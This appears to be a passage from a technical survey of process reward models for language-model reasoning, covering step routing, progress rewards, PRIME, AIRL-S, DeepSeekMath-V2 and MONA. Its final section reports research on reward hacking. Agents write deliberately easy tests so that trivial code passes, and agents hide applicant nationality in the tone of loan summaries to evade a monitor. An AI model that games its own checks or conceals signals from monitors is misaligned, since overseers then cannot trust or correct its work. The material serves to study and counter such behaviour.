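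The proof is about maximising the PRM's score at a single step and leaves out how that step affects later ones. The best threshold also depends on the prefix, because $R$ does, but RSD uses one threshold throughout. When the team compared rules using similar amounts of compute, the fixed threshold was still more accurate than several smoother rules, and referring drafts at random did worst.

A stricter threshold can lower RSD's accuracy when the large model is not the better one. On the science and engineering questions of MMLU STEM, the large model, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, scored 57.4% alone. RSD, with a 1.5-billion-weight small model and PRM, scored 71.7% at a threshold of 0.6 but only 59.3% at 0.9, presumably because the stricter threshold sent more steps to a model that was worse at these questions.

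### What RSD saves

The table shows RSD's accuracy with a 7-billion-weight PRM and a threshold of 0.7. The averages cover six benchmarks.

| Small and large model | MATH-500, large model alone | MATH-500, RSD | Average, large model alone | Average, RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 85.6 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 77.4 | 75.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
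| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 49.4 | 50.4 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

RSD is about as accurate as the large model alone, so its main benefit is that it needs less computation. Liao and colleagues estimate that RSD with the 7B and 72B pair needed nearly 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations on MATH-500 than the 72B model alone. The saving comes mostly from easy problems. With the 1.5B and 7B pair, the small model solved 84% of the easiest problems without using the large model, compared with 19% of the hardest.

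RSD also beat PRM-guided beam search on MATH-500, by 82.6% to 78.2%, when both used a 1.5B PRM. But beam search generated answers with only the 1.5B model, while RSD could also use a 7B model that scores 83.2% by itself. Outside mathematics and science, RSD fell short of the large model. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, its answers won 18.9% of comparisons, against 24.5% for the large model and 7.1% for the small one. No general-purpose PRM was available for that test, so the team scored steps with a reward model built for complete answers.

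The 4.4 figure includes the PRM's computation, but probably not all of it. Liao and colleagues count about 18 PRM calls per problem and liken them to generating 18 tokens. This is a reasonable way to estimate time, because a model can read a whole step in one pass. But reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so a 7B PRM that reads the full solution does roughly as much arithmetic as the 7B model that drafted it. If the estimate counted only 18 tokens, including the rest would reduce the saving from 4.4 times to about 3.1 times. The 72B model must also read the small model's text before continuing it, which would reduce the saving further.

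*Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) separately reran RSD with models closer in size and found a smaller saving in computation. It paired the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models with a 1.5B PRM. RSD matched the 7B model on MATH-500, at 79.8% against 79.6%, with half the operations.

Handing control back to the small model after each referral accounts for an important part of the saving. *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting the large model finish the solution after the first referral, using Qwen2.5-3B as the small model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the large one. It measured how many tokens Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a percentage of the tokens Claude would have written alone. On MATH-500, Claude had to write 25% when control returned to Qwen after each referral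 and 39% when Claude finished the solution. On AIME problems, the figures were 43% and 68%.

### Asking whether the large model would do better

RSD sends a step to the large model when the small model's draft scores poorly, whether or not the large model would improve on it. *ARBITRAGE* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, December 2025) bases the decision on how much the large model is expected to improve on the draft. The table compares the two approaches on three steps, using invented scores and an RSD threshold of 0.7.

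| Draft's score | Large model's score | Gain | RSD | Arbitrage's ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Refer | Keep |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Refer | Refer |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Keep | Refer |

Each rule makes two referrals, but RSD raises the total score by 0.4 and the ideal rule raises it by 0.6. On the first step, RSD uses the large model without raising the score. This can happen when both models make the same mistake, or when the PRM underrates a correct step regardless of which model writes it. In one geometry problem about a regular heptagon, RSD rejected two correct steps, and the large model's replacements were almost identical to the drafts.

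When RSD referred 70% of steps to the large model, the rewrite did not raise the score for about 40% of all steps, or more than half of the referrals. The share of wasted referrals stayed near 60% over a wide range of thresholds, so a lower threshold reduces waste mainly by reducing referrals overall.

The ideal rule has both models write every step and keeps the large model's version if its score exceeds the small model's by more than a threshold. Maheswaran and colleagues prove that this maximises the total score for a given number of steps taken from the large model. Their proof assumes that the choice at one step doesn't affect later scores, which is unrealistic because the chosen step becomes part of the next prefix. The rule would also save no computation, since it runs the large model on every step.

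### Training the router

Maheswaran and colleagues therefore train a small model, the router, to predict the ideal rule's decision from the prefix and the draft alone. They have both models write the next step from the same prefixes on 30,000 mathematics problems. A PRM scores both versions, and the label is "refer" if the large model's step scores higher and "keep" otherwise. To make the labels less noisy, they can also average the scores of several steps by the large model.

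With Llama models, 62% of the labels were "keep". A router trained on such unbalanced data referred too few steps, so the team dropped "keep" examples at random until the labels were balanced. They also tagged each earlier step with the model that wrote it, since repeated referrals suggest a hard problem. The router starts as a 1.5-billion-weight PRM and learns to output the probability that the large model would do better. During generation, it replaces the PRM, and the program refers a step when this probability exceeds a threshold.

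On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Arbitrage was up to 1.97 times as fast as RSD at equal accuracy, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights. On MATH-500, it was up to 1.62 times as fast, using an 8B model and a compressed copy of it as the small model. Both figures compare Arbitrage with RSD, not with the large model alone.

The router roughly approximates the ideal rule. It classified 70% of the "keep" steps and 73% of the "refer" steps correctly, but the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gains was only 0.15, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The router is still useful. If the large model can improve 38% of drafts, as in the Llama training data, then at these accuracies about 60% of the router's referrals raise the score, compared with about 40% of RSD's.

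### Better according to the PRM

Both methods treat a higher PRM score as a better step. Suppose the small model writes "25 × 3 = 85", the large model would write "25 × 3 = 75", and the PRM gives both 0.9. RSD keeps the 85. In Arbitrage's training data, referring the step to the large model gains nothing in score, so the label is "keep" and the router learns to accept this kind of mistake. Neither method deletes earlier steps, so if a later step is referred, the large model has to continue from a prefix that contains the 85. When Zhou and colleagues had a teacher take over after 300 tokens of a student's text, the teacher did barely better than the student.

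One safeguard is to train the router on final answers. Kapoor and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing each token the large model writes. Their router takes as input the current step's PRM score, the lowest earlier score, and the step's length and position, so it can learn how much to rely on the scores. To test this, they gave the PRM wrongly formatted input, which made its scores much noisier. On OlympiadBench, a plain threshold then needed 83% of the large model's usual tokens to close 95% of the accuracy gap, up from 47% with clean scores. The trained router needed 45% with noisy scores. But no router of this kind can distinguish 85 from 75 if the PRM gives them the same score and the router's other inputs are also the same.

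Other methods don't use a PRM. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses the models' confidence, together with signals of how well a step is grounded in the preceding text. This removes the need for an external judge, but a model can assign high confidence to its own mistakes.

### What an operator can adjust

An operator can change the threshold after deployment without retraining either model, and can use different values for different tasks or customers. In RSD, a higher threshold sends more steps to the large model. Kapoor and colleagues timed RSD on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Each problem took 6.2 seconds at a threshold of 0.1, 9.0 at 0.4 and 12.1 at 0.7, compared with 17.1 for the 32B model alone. They don't report accuracy for these runs, so the results don't show how accuracy changes with the threshold.

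Referring more steps to the large model doesn't always improve accuracy. With the 7B and 72B models on MATH-500, RSD's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% when the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A PRM score of 0.7 also has no fixed meaning, so operators usually find a good threshold by trial and error. Si and colleagues instead let the operator choose a target, such as solving 98% of the problems the large model would solve, and adjust the threshold during the router's training to meet it.

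A threshold is easier to interpret if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of steps scored 0.7 are correct. *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a threshold of $\tau$, the share of wrong steps among those the program keeps is then at most $1-\tau$. This limit applies to steps, not whole tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, up to 10% of kept steps may be wrong. If errors occurred at that rate and were independent, 65% of tasks with ten kept steps would contain at least one error.

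Mao and colleagues tested this on agents that operate websites. A 2-billion-weight model proposes four actions, and a separate judge looks at the screenshot and estimates the probability that each is right. The program keeps the highest-rated action if its estimated probability reaches a set threshold, and otherwise calls an 8-billion-weight model. Choosing the highest-rated of four favours actions that the judge overrates, so the scores have to be calibrated for the chosen actions. With a threshold of 0.5, 23% of steps went to the large model, both on the development data and on websites the team had not used before. On those new websites, the combination got 66.8% of steps right, compared with 63.3% for the large model alone.

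Adjusting the threshold changes how often the large model writes a step, but changing what counts as a good step requires a different judge. Replacing one of the two language models is easier with RSD than with Arbitrage. RSD's PRM can score steps from any model, although the best threshold may shift. Arbitrage's router was trained to predict the difference between two particular models, so replacing either one requires new training data and a new router.

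## Step rewards used both in training and in search

Guided decoding needs a trained scorer, and it would be convenient to reuse the reward model from training. Math-Shepherd used its PRM for both purposes, but after a solver had been trained with the PRM, plain majority voting was better than the PRM at choosing among that solver's answers. Later designs change what the reward measures or keep updating the reward model as the policy changes.

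### Value and progress

A PRM that scores a step by its value also gives the step credit for everything before it. Suppose a model has reached "45 left" in the pencil problem and will finish correctly 95% of the time. If it next writes "We want the number per classroom", its chance of success is still 95%, so the step scores 0.95 without having improved that chance. Another solution contains "55 left" and has a value of 0.20. Its next step, "Wait, 120 − 75 is 45", scores only 0.90, even though it raises the value by 0.70.

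Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in value instead. If $V^{\mu}(h)$ is the value of prefix $h$ for a model $\mu$, the progress made by step $s$ is

$$A^{\mu}(s\mid h)=V^{\mu}(hs)-V^{\mu}(h)$$

The restatement scores 0 and the correction scores +0.70. The model $\mu$, called the prover, is normally different from the base policy $\pi$, which writes the solutions. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict the prover's progress.

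Progress alone is a weak indicator of how promising a solution is, so the full score of a step is $V^{\pi}(hs)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s\mid h)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The table shows this score for an example from the paper, with $\alpha=0.5$ and, for simplicity, the base policy as its own prover.

| Prefix | Value before | Value after | Progress | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
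| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A beam of width 2 that ranks by value keeps the top two steps from A, although the second made success less likely. The full score keeps one step from each prefix. If the values are exact, the step at 0.55 is still more likely to lead to success than the one at 0.50, but keeping the latter lets the search continue with a second approach. Estimated values also contain errors, and Setlur and colleagues found that the full score predicted the final outcome better than value alone, especially early in a solution.

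### How strong the prover should be

Using the base policy as its own prover does not improve training. Subtracting $V^{\pi}(h)$ to compute progress leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged, because $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the same for every possible next step. Adding $\alpha$ times the policy's own progress therefore only multiplies the usual update by $1+\alpha$.

A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds, regardless of the step, so both show almost no progress. One way to vary a prover's strength is to let it sample $K$ solutions from the base policy and succeed if any is correct. If the base policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose one step leaves $p$ at 0.4 and another leaves it at 0.1.

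| $K$ | Prover's success after the better step | After the worse step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues ran beam search on Gemma 2B with provers from $K=2$ to $K=32$, $K=4$ worked best at every beam width.

A large gap doesn't help if the prover prefers steps that are useless to the base policy. For an idealised update with exact values, they prove that the base policy improves by at least a constant times

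$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is negative when the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the base policy.

Under this formula, the prover can be weaker than the base policy. In search, the 27B-parameter Gemma model did better with a 9B prover than with one of its own size. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and 9B policies. A strong prover tends to solve the problem its own way, regardless of what the base policy wrote. The team tried giving the 9B prover more credit for finishing in fewer steps, but it still did worse than the 2B prover, probably because it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

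### Gains in search and in reinforcement learning

For search, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on MATH and compared PAV-guided beam search with best-of-N, where an outcome reward model picked the solution. Beam search was 8 to 10 points more accurate. It is unclear how much computation it saved, because the paper's abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times and its discussion gives 5 to 10 times. Some of the accuracy gain came from the PAV being a better scorer. With the 9B model, using the PAV only to rank finished solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points.

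Adding progress to the outcome reward in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test set to about 25.8% for the 2B policy and 55.7% for the 9B policy, 6 to 7 points above training with outcome rewards alone. Three runs of each differed by less than 0.3 points. The progress-trained policies matched the outcome-only accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the updates, and their attempts stayed more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained 2B policy solved fewer problems than the model had before reinforcement learning, while the progress-trained policy solved more.

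Rewarding progress rather than value mattered most in training. When the team rewarded each step with the base policy's value, as PRMs for search often do, accuracy soon fell while the reward kept rising. When they used a strong prover's value, the policy learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that has a high value but makes no progress. Exact progress scores also add up to the final outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success, so a policy can't raise the total by padding a solution. The PAVs remained useful through thousands of updates without retraining, unlike PURE's fixed PRM.

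The same reward definition therefore works for both uses, but the tuned rewards differ. In search, the weight on progress was 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. In training, it was 5.0 for the 2B policy and 3.0 for the 9B. The paper's recommended ranges, 0.1 to 0.7 for search and 1.5 to 5.5 for training, do not overlap. The prover was also different, best-of-4 in search and the plain 2B model in training. A developer who tuned this reward for one use would have to retune it for the other.

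### PRIME: token rewards from outcomes

Keeping a PRM accurate while the policy changes normally requires new step labels for each batch of solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this with PRIME, a method from February 2025 that needs only final answers. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token compares its probability with that of a fixed reference model:

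$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

If the reward model gives "55" a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.6, the reward at $\beta=0.05$ is −0.09. On-policy distillation uses a similar log ratio, but with a stronger teacher's probability in the numerator and the student's in the denominator.

The token rewards add up to one score for the whole solution. Training raises this score for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others, and the model has to spread the difference over the tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the idea and found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further.

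In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems and a program checks the answers. A filter then removes problems that are too easy or too hard. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. PRIME then updates both the reward model and the policy on the same solutions. Each token's advantage is an outcome term plus the sum of the token rewards from that token onwards, each measured against the policy's other solutions.

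Cui and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 28.8 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The table shows the average after 240 rounds with each of four policy-gradient algorithms. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each solution with the average of the others. REINFORCE, the simplest of the four, has no baseline.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
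|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

PRIME helped in every case, though by less than two points in two of them. With RLOO, it needed 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward, and it went on to reach 43.9 after 592 rounds.

Updating the reward model was essential. The team also trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions. When they left it fixed, it was the most accurate at first but got steadily worse, while the updated models improved. The best policy came from a reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy and so initially gave every token a reward of zero. Accuracy here means scoring a correct solution above a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the scores of individual steps were right.

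PRIME's step scores may matter less than they seem to. Without discounting, the rewards from one token onwards add up to the score of the whole solution minus the score of the prefix. The prefix's score acts as a baseline, so PRIME in effect combines a learned grade for the finished solution with a baseline that changes from token to token. In a comparison based on REINFORCE, the baseline alone raised the average from 36.0 to 36.6, and adding the learned grade raised it to 37.8.

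In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise object that PRIME only distributes the outcome reward over the steps. They also got mixed results when they ran PRIME on other models. On mathematics, PRIME scored 29.9 against 31.7 for outcome rewards with Qwen2.5-3B, and 39.3 against 38.4 with Qwen3-4B. On coding, PRIME was 1.1 points ahead with the smaller model and 4.4 points behind with the larger. They were testing a rival method and used default settings where they could, so PRIME might do better with tuning.

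### AIRL-S: telling correct solutions from current ones

PRIME's main experiments use its reward for training. AIRL-S, from August 2025, was designed for training and search together. In *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator, a model that tries to tell steps in correct reference solutions from steps in the policy's current rollouts. For step $s$ after prefix $h$, its estimate that the step comes from a reference solution is

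$$D(s\mid h)=\frac{e^{f(hs)}}{e^{f(hs)}+\pi_\theta(s\mid h)}$$

where $f$ is a learned score. The reward is the log odds of this estimate, which simplifies to

$$r(s\mid h)=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=f(hs)-\log\pi_\theta(s\mid h)$$

The policy earns more for steps that the discriminator mistakes for reference steps. As the policy improves, the discriminator trains on its new rollouts.

The references in the experiments are the policy's own correct solutions, so the ideal reward for a prefix is the log of the ratio of the prefix's value to the policy's overall success rate on the problem. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, but 60% of the time once it has written a certain prefix. By Bayes' rule, that prefix is three times as common among its correct solutions as among all its solutions, so a perfect discriminator would give a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. AIRL-S thus measures value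 rather than progress, and a step that restates the problem keeps the reward of the step before it.

Value rewards led to hacking in Setlur and colleagues' training runs. AIRL-S has two protections that those runs lacked or used differently: the reward model changes with the policy, and GRPO's outcome objective has equal weight:

$$J=\lambda J_{\text{AIRL}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{GRPO}},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

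Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 mathematics and coding questions. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 57.5. The model improved on all eight, but more than a third of the total gain came from AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, where its score rose from 33.7 to 59.0. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 6.2 points.

These figures include the effect of the outcome reward. In a separate comparison, the full method had better training and validation accuracy than GRPO alone, but the paper doesn't report the GRPO-only model's benchmark scores. Solutions also became longer with AIRL-S, which the paper presents as a benefit without testing whether the added steps help.

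### Is the training reward the best guide for search?

The main evidence for the title's claim comes from choosing among 64 finished solutions. Across four solvers and three mathematics benchmarks, the AIRL-S reward beat Math-Shepherd's PRM by an average of 2.4 points and EurusPRM, a fixed reward model built on the same log ratio as PRIME, by 1.4. These scorers differ in their training data and in the models they started from, so the comparison shows that AIRL-S produced a good scorer but does not show that learning the reward during reinforcement learning made it good.

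Jin and colleagues also trained PRIME and AIRL-S from the same model and let each select with its own reward.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, one answer | 16.7 | 55.4 | 78.4 | 50.2 |
| PRIME, 64 solutions | 20.0 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 55.6 |
| AIRL-S, one answer | 26.7 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 55.3 |
| AIRL-S, 64 solutions | 30.0 | 67.5 | 86.4 | 61.3 |

Selecting among several answers adds 5.4 points for PRIME and 6.0 for AIRL-S. AIRL-S has almost all of its lead over PRIME when each model gives only one answer, so the lead comes mainly from a better policy rather than a better guide for selection.

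Selection also relied on voting. By default, the program takes the lowest step reward in each solution, adds these up for all solutions with the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. (The rewards can be negative, and summing negative rewards would penalise popular answers, so the program presumably rescales them.) The team compared five selection rules on MATH-500, including a plain majority vote, and the two that returned the single highest-scoring solution did worst. The reward therefore improved voting but was unreliable by itself, which suggests it may work poorly in search, where the program relies on individual scores at every step.

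Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search guided by AIRL-S outperformed majority voting with the same number of solutions. But the paper compares reward models only on finished solutions, so it doesn't show that AIRL-S guides these searches better than another PRM would.

Search may also choose badly among partial solutions, because it can find rare errors in the reward model that training has not corrected. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of flawed step once in 10,000 steps, and the reward model overrates it. A training batch of 1,024 ten-step solutions contains about one such step, which is too few to teach the reward model much. If the policy begins to exploit the error, the flawed step becomes common, the solutions containing it get wrong answers, and the next updates to the reward model lower the step's reward. During search, both models are fixed, so the error is not corrected.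 With 64 candidates at each of ten steps, the flawed step appears on about 6% of problems, and search is likely to keep it each time.

The discriminator gets the least training on the problems that most need search. AIRL-S draws its training questions from a store of correct solutions, so the discriminator never trains on a problem if the policy has never solved it and nobody has supplied a solution. On problems the policy always solves, the ideal reward is zero for every step, so the reward is informative only on problems the policy solves some of the time.

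Jin and colleagues argue that their reward can transfer to other models because, in theory, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning gives rewards that don't depend on an environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states. In text generation these rules never change, since adding a step to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the reward to work on unusual prefixes. The formula also contains the policy's probability for each step, and the paper doesn't explain which model's probability to use when another model writes the solution.

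A later method gives more direct evidence that a reward can remain useful beyond the policy it was learned with. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the policy's own attempts. They then froze it and used it, without known answers, to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on MATH. This worked about as well as training on correct answers. On AIME 2024, choosing solutions by their average reward also beat majority voting, and accuracy rose with the number of samples. These results support reusing the reward for training and for ranking finished solutions, but again the experiments did not test it on partial ones.

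Their first attempts at this kind of adversarial training were unstable. They fixed this by treating the policy's correct solutions as extra expert examples and using only its failures as negative ones. AIRL-S includes correct rollouts among its negatives, so its discriminator sometimes learns to give good steps low scores because the current policy generated them.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on policy learning, which it calls their main use. Setlur and colleagues found that value scores that helped search ruined training, so a ranking test is not enough. Rewards that help training also need to be tested in search. A fair test of AIRL-S would keep the policy and the beam search fixed and compare its reward with a PRM of the same size, trained on the same solutions plus some of the prefixes that search selects.

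### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for whole proofs

DeepSeek built a much larger system of this kind that doesn't score individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a complete proof, writes an analysis of its problems and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. A proof gets 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps. The team used this verifier to reward a proof writer during training, then used verification again to guide a search for better proofs.

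Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores. However, it could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its rating in the first verifier's reward. On held-out proofs, the quality of the first verifier's analyses, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

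The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward, apart from a check on format, was

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ depends on how closely its own score matched the verifier's and on whether its analysis was sound. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns nothing, but the same proof with an honest and accurate analysis earns 0.24. Before this change, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

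As the writer improved, it produced proofs whose errors a single check could miss. To label these, the team ran many checks on each proof and had the second verifier test whether the reported faults were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no check found a real fault, it got 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. PRIME and AIRL-S use known answers to keep their rewards up to date, but most proof problems don't have known answers.

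The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a revised proof from each pair. It stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. Search tends to select flawed proofs that pass a check by luck, and repeated checks make this less likely. If each check has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, and the checks are independent, all 64 miss it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help with flaws the verifier never recognises.

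The final model, which wrote and checked the proofs itself, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

This is stronger evidence for using one judge in both roles than the 7-billion-weight experiments provide, but it concerns a different kind of judge. The verifier explains its verdict and always grades a finished proof, so it never has to predict whether a partial proof will succeed. Shao and colleagues don't report a run with a fixed verifier, so it is unclear how much of the result came from updating it.

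## How step-level training affects what overseers can see

Most of the experiments so far evaluate step-level supervision by accuracy, but some researchers favour it because people may be able to check the steps of a task even when they can't judge its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, made this argument in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They credit most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and to Jon Uesato, who led the GSM8K study of human step labels.

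### The safety case for supervising process

An outcome measure records whether a result seems good, which can differ from whether it is good. Training on the measure rewards anything that raises it, including tampering with the sensors or records behind it, and more capable systems will find more ways to do this. If an overseer (the person or model that supplies the reward) instead approves each step only after understanding what it contributes, the model being trained gains much less from a long plan that nobody understands. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun add that for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, outcomes arrive too late to train on.

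The argument requires tasks that divide into steps that are meaningful on their own. Competition also works against process-based systems, because developers can almost always improve a metric by optimising the whole system for it, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. The essay suggests that a process-based system could prevent this by rejecting changes that blur a component's role. One reader objected that the people maintaining the system would have little reason to include such a rule. DeepSeek-R1 and Mellum 2 were trained with rewards for correct answers, which fits that objection.

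Step scores alone don't provide the safety benefit either. The sum-form return credits each step with all later rewards, so training can still reinforce a harmless-looking step that sets up a later reward.

### How MONA changes the return

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA gives step $i$ the return

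$$R_i^{\text{MONA}}=r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the chance of success at the task. This amounts to setting the discount factor in the sum-form return to zero, so the model learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

The MONA overseer's approval resembles the progress that Setlur and colleagues reward. But Setlur and colleagues estimate progress from sampled continuations, while the overseer has to predict it without seeing what the step leads to. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out several automatic labelling methods, including Math-Shepherd's.

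MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent can get undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps. It does not address single-step hacking. The film-trailer agent, for example, inspected more and more frames because each inspection scored well on its own, and a shorter horizon would not have removed that incentive.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the paper's environments, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash solves small Python problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the problem. The agent then writes the program, and its reward for this step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The reward for the tests is weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

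One problem asks whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. An agent can write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then write a program that always returns "True", which passes them all. The table compares this strategy with using a varied set of tests. Its figures are based on an assumed average pass rate of 70% for the agent's programs on varied tests, and they omit small terms for formatting, the number of tests and code length.

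| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Return for the test-writing step, ordinary | Return for the test-writing step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isosceles and other triangles | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Only isosceles triangles | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because they make the agent's next step easier. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from making the tests easy when it writes them, even though the overseer never notices that they are too easy.

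Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with MONA and ten with ordinary training, using identical rewards. The ordinary agents learned to write overly simple tests. They earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced those hacks.

The equal returns in the MONA column also show a limit of the method. They don't favour varied tests, so the good result depends partly on what the model already tends to write. The team had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it otherwise solved these problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the agents explored. A MONA agent can also still cheat within the second step alone, by writing a program that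 recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

### A hidden signal in loan summaries

In another environment, an agent must rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in that text. The team built the data so that nationality always predicts the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

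Agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, an agent described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but wrote that the same finances left an English applicant with "very little disposable income". When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the same change had almost no effect on their scores.

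An accidental result suggests that the reward for the final decision was enough to teach the agents the hidden signal, even without the monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the team reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agents still left nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

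They then replaced the overseer's prediction with an observed result. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the outcome served as the approval. Hacking returned even with MONA's short horizon, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. A PRM trained on sampled continuations similarly depends on how another model responds to a step. A step can earn a high value because it leads that model to the right answer, whether or not an overseer would understand or approve of how it does so.

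### What MONA can cost

The overseer's judgement limits what a MONA agent can learn. Suppose an unusual method works 90% of the time, but the overseer scores it 0.3 because its first steps look pointless. The standard method works 60% of the time and scores 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning would find the better method, while MONA would teach the standard one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so MONA would probably not have taught it.

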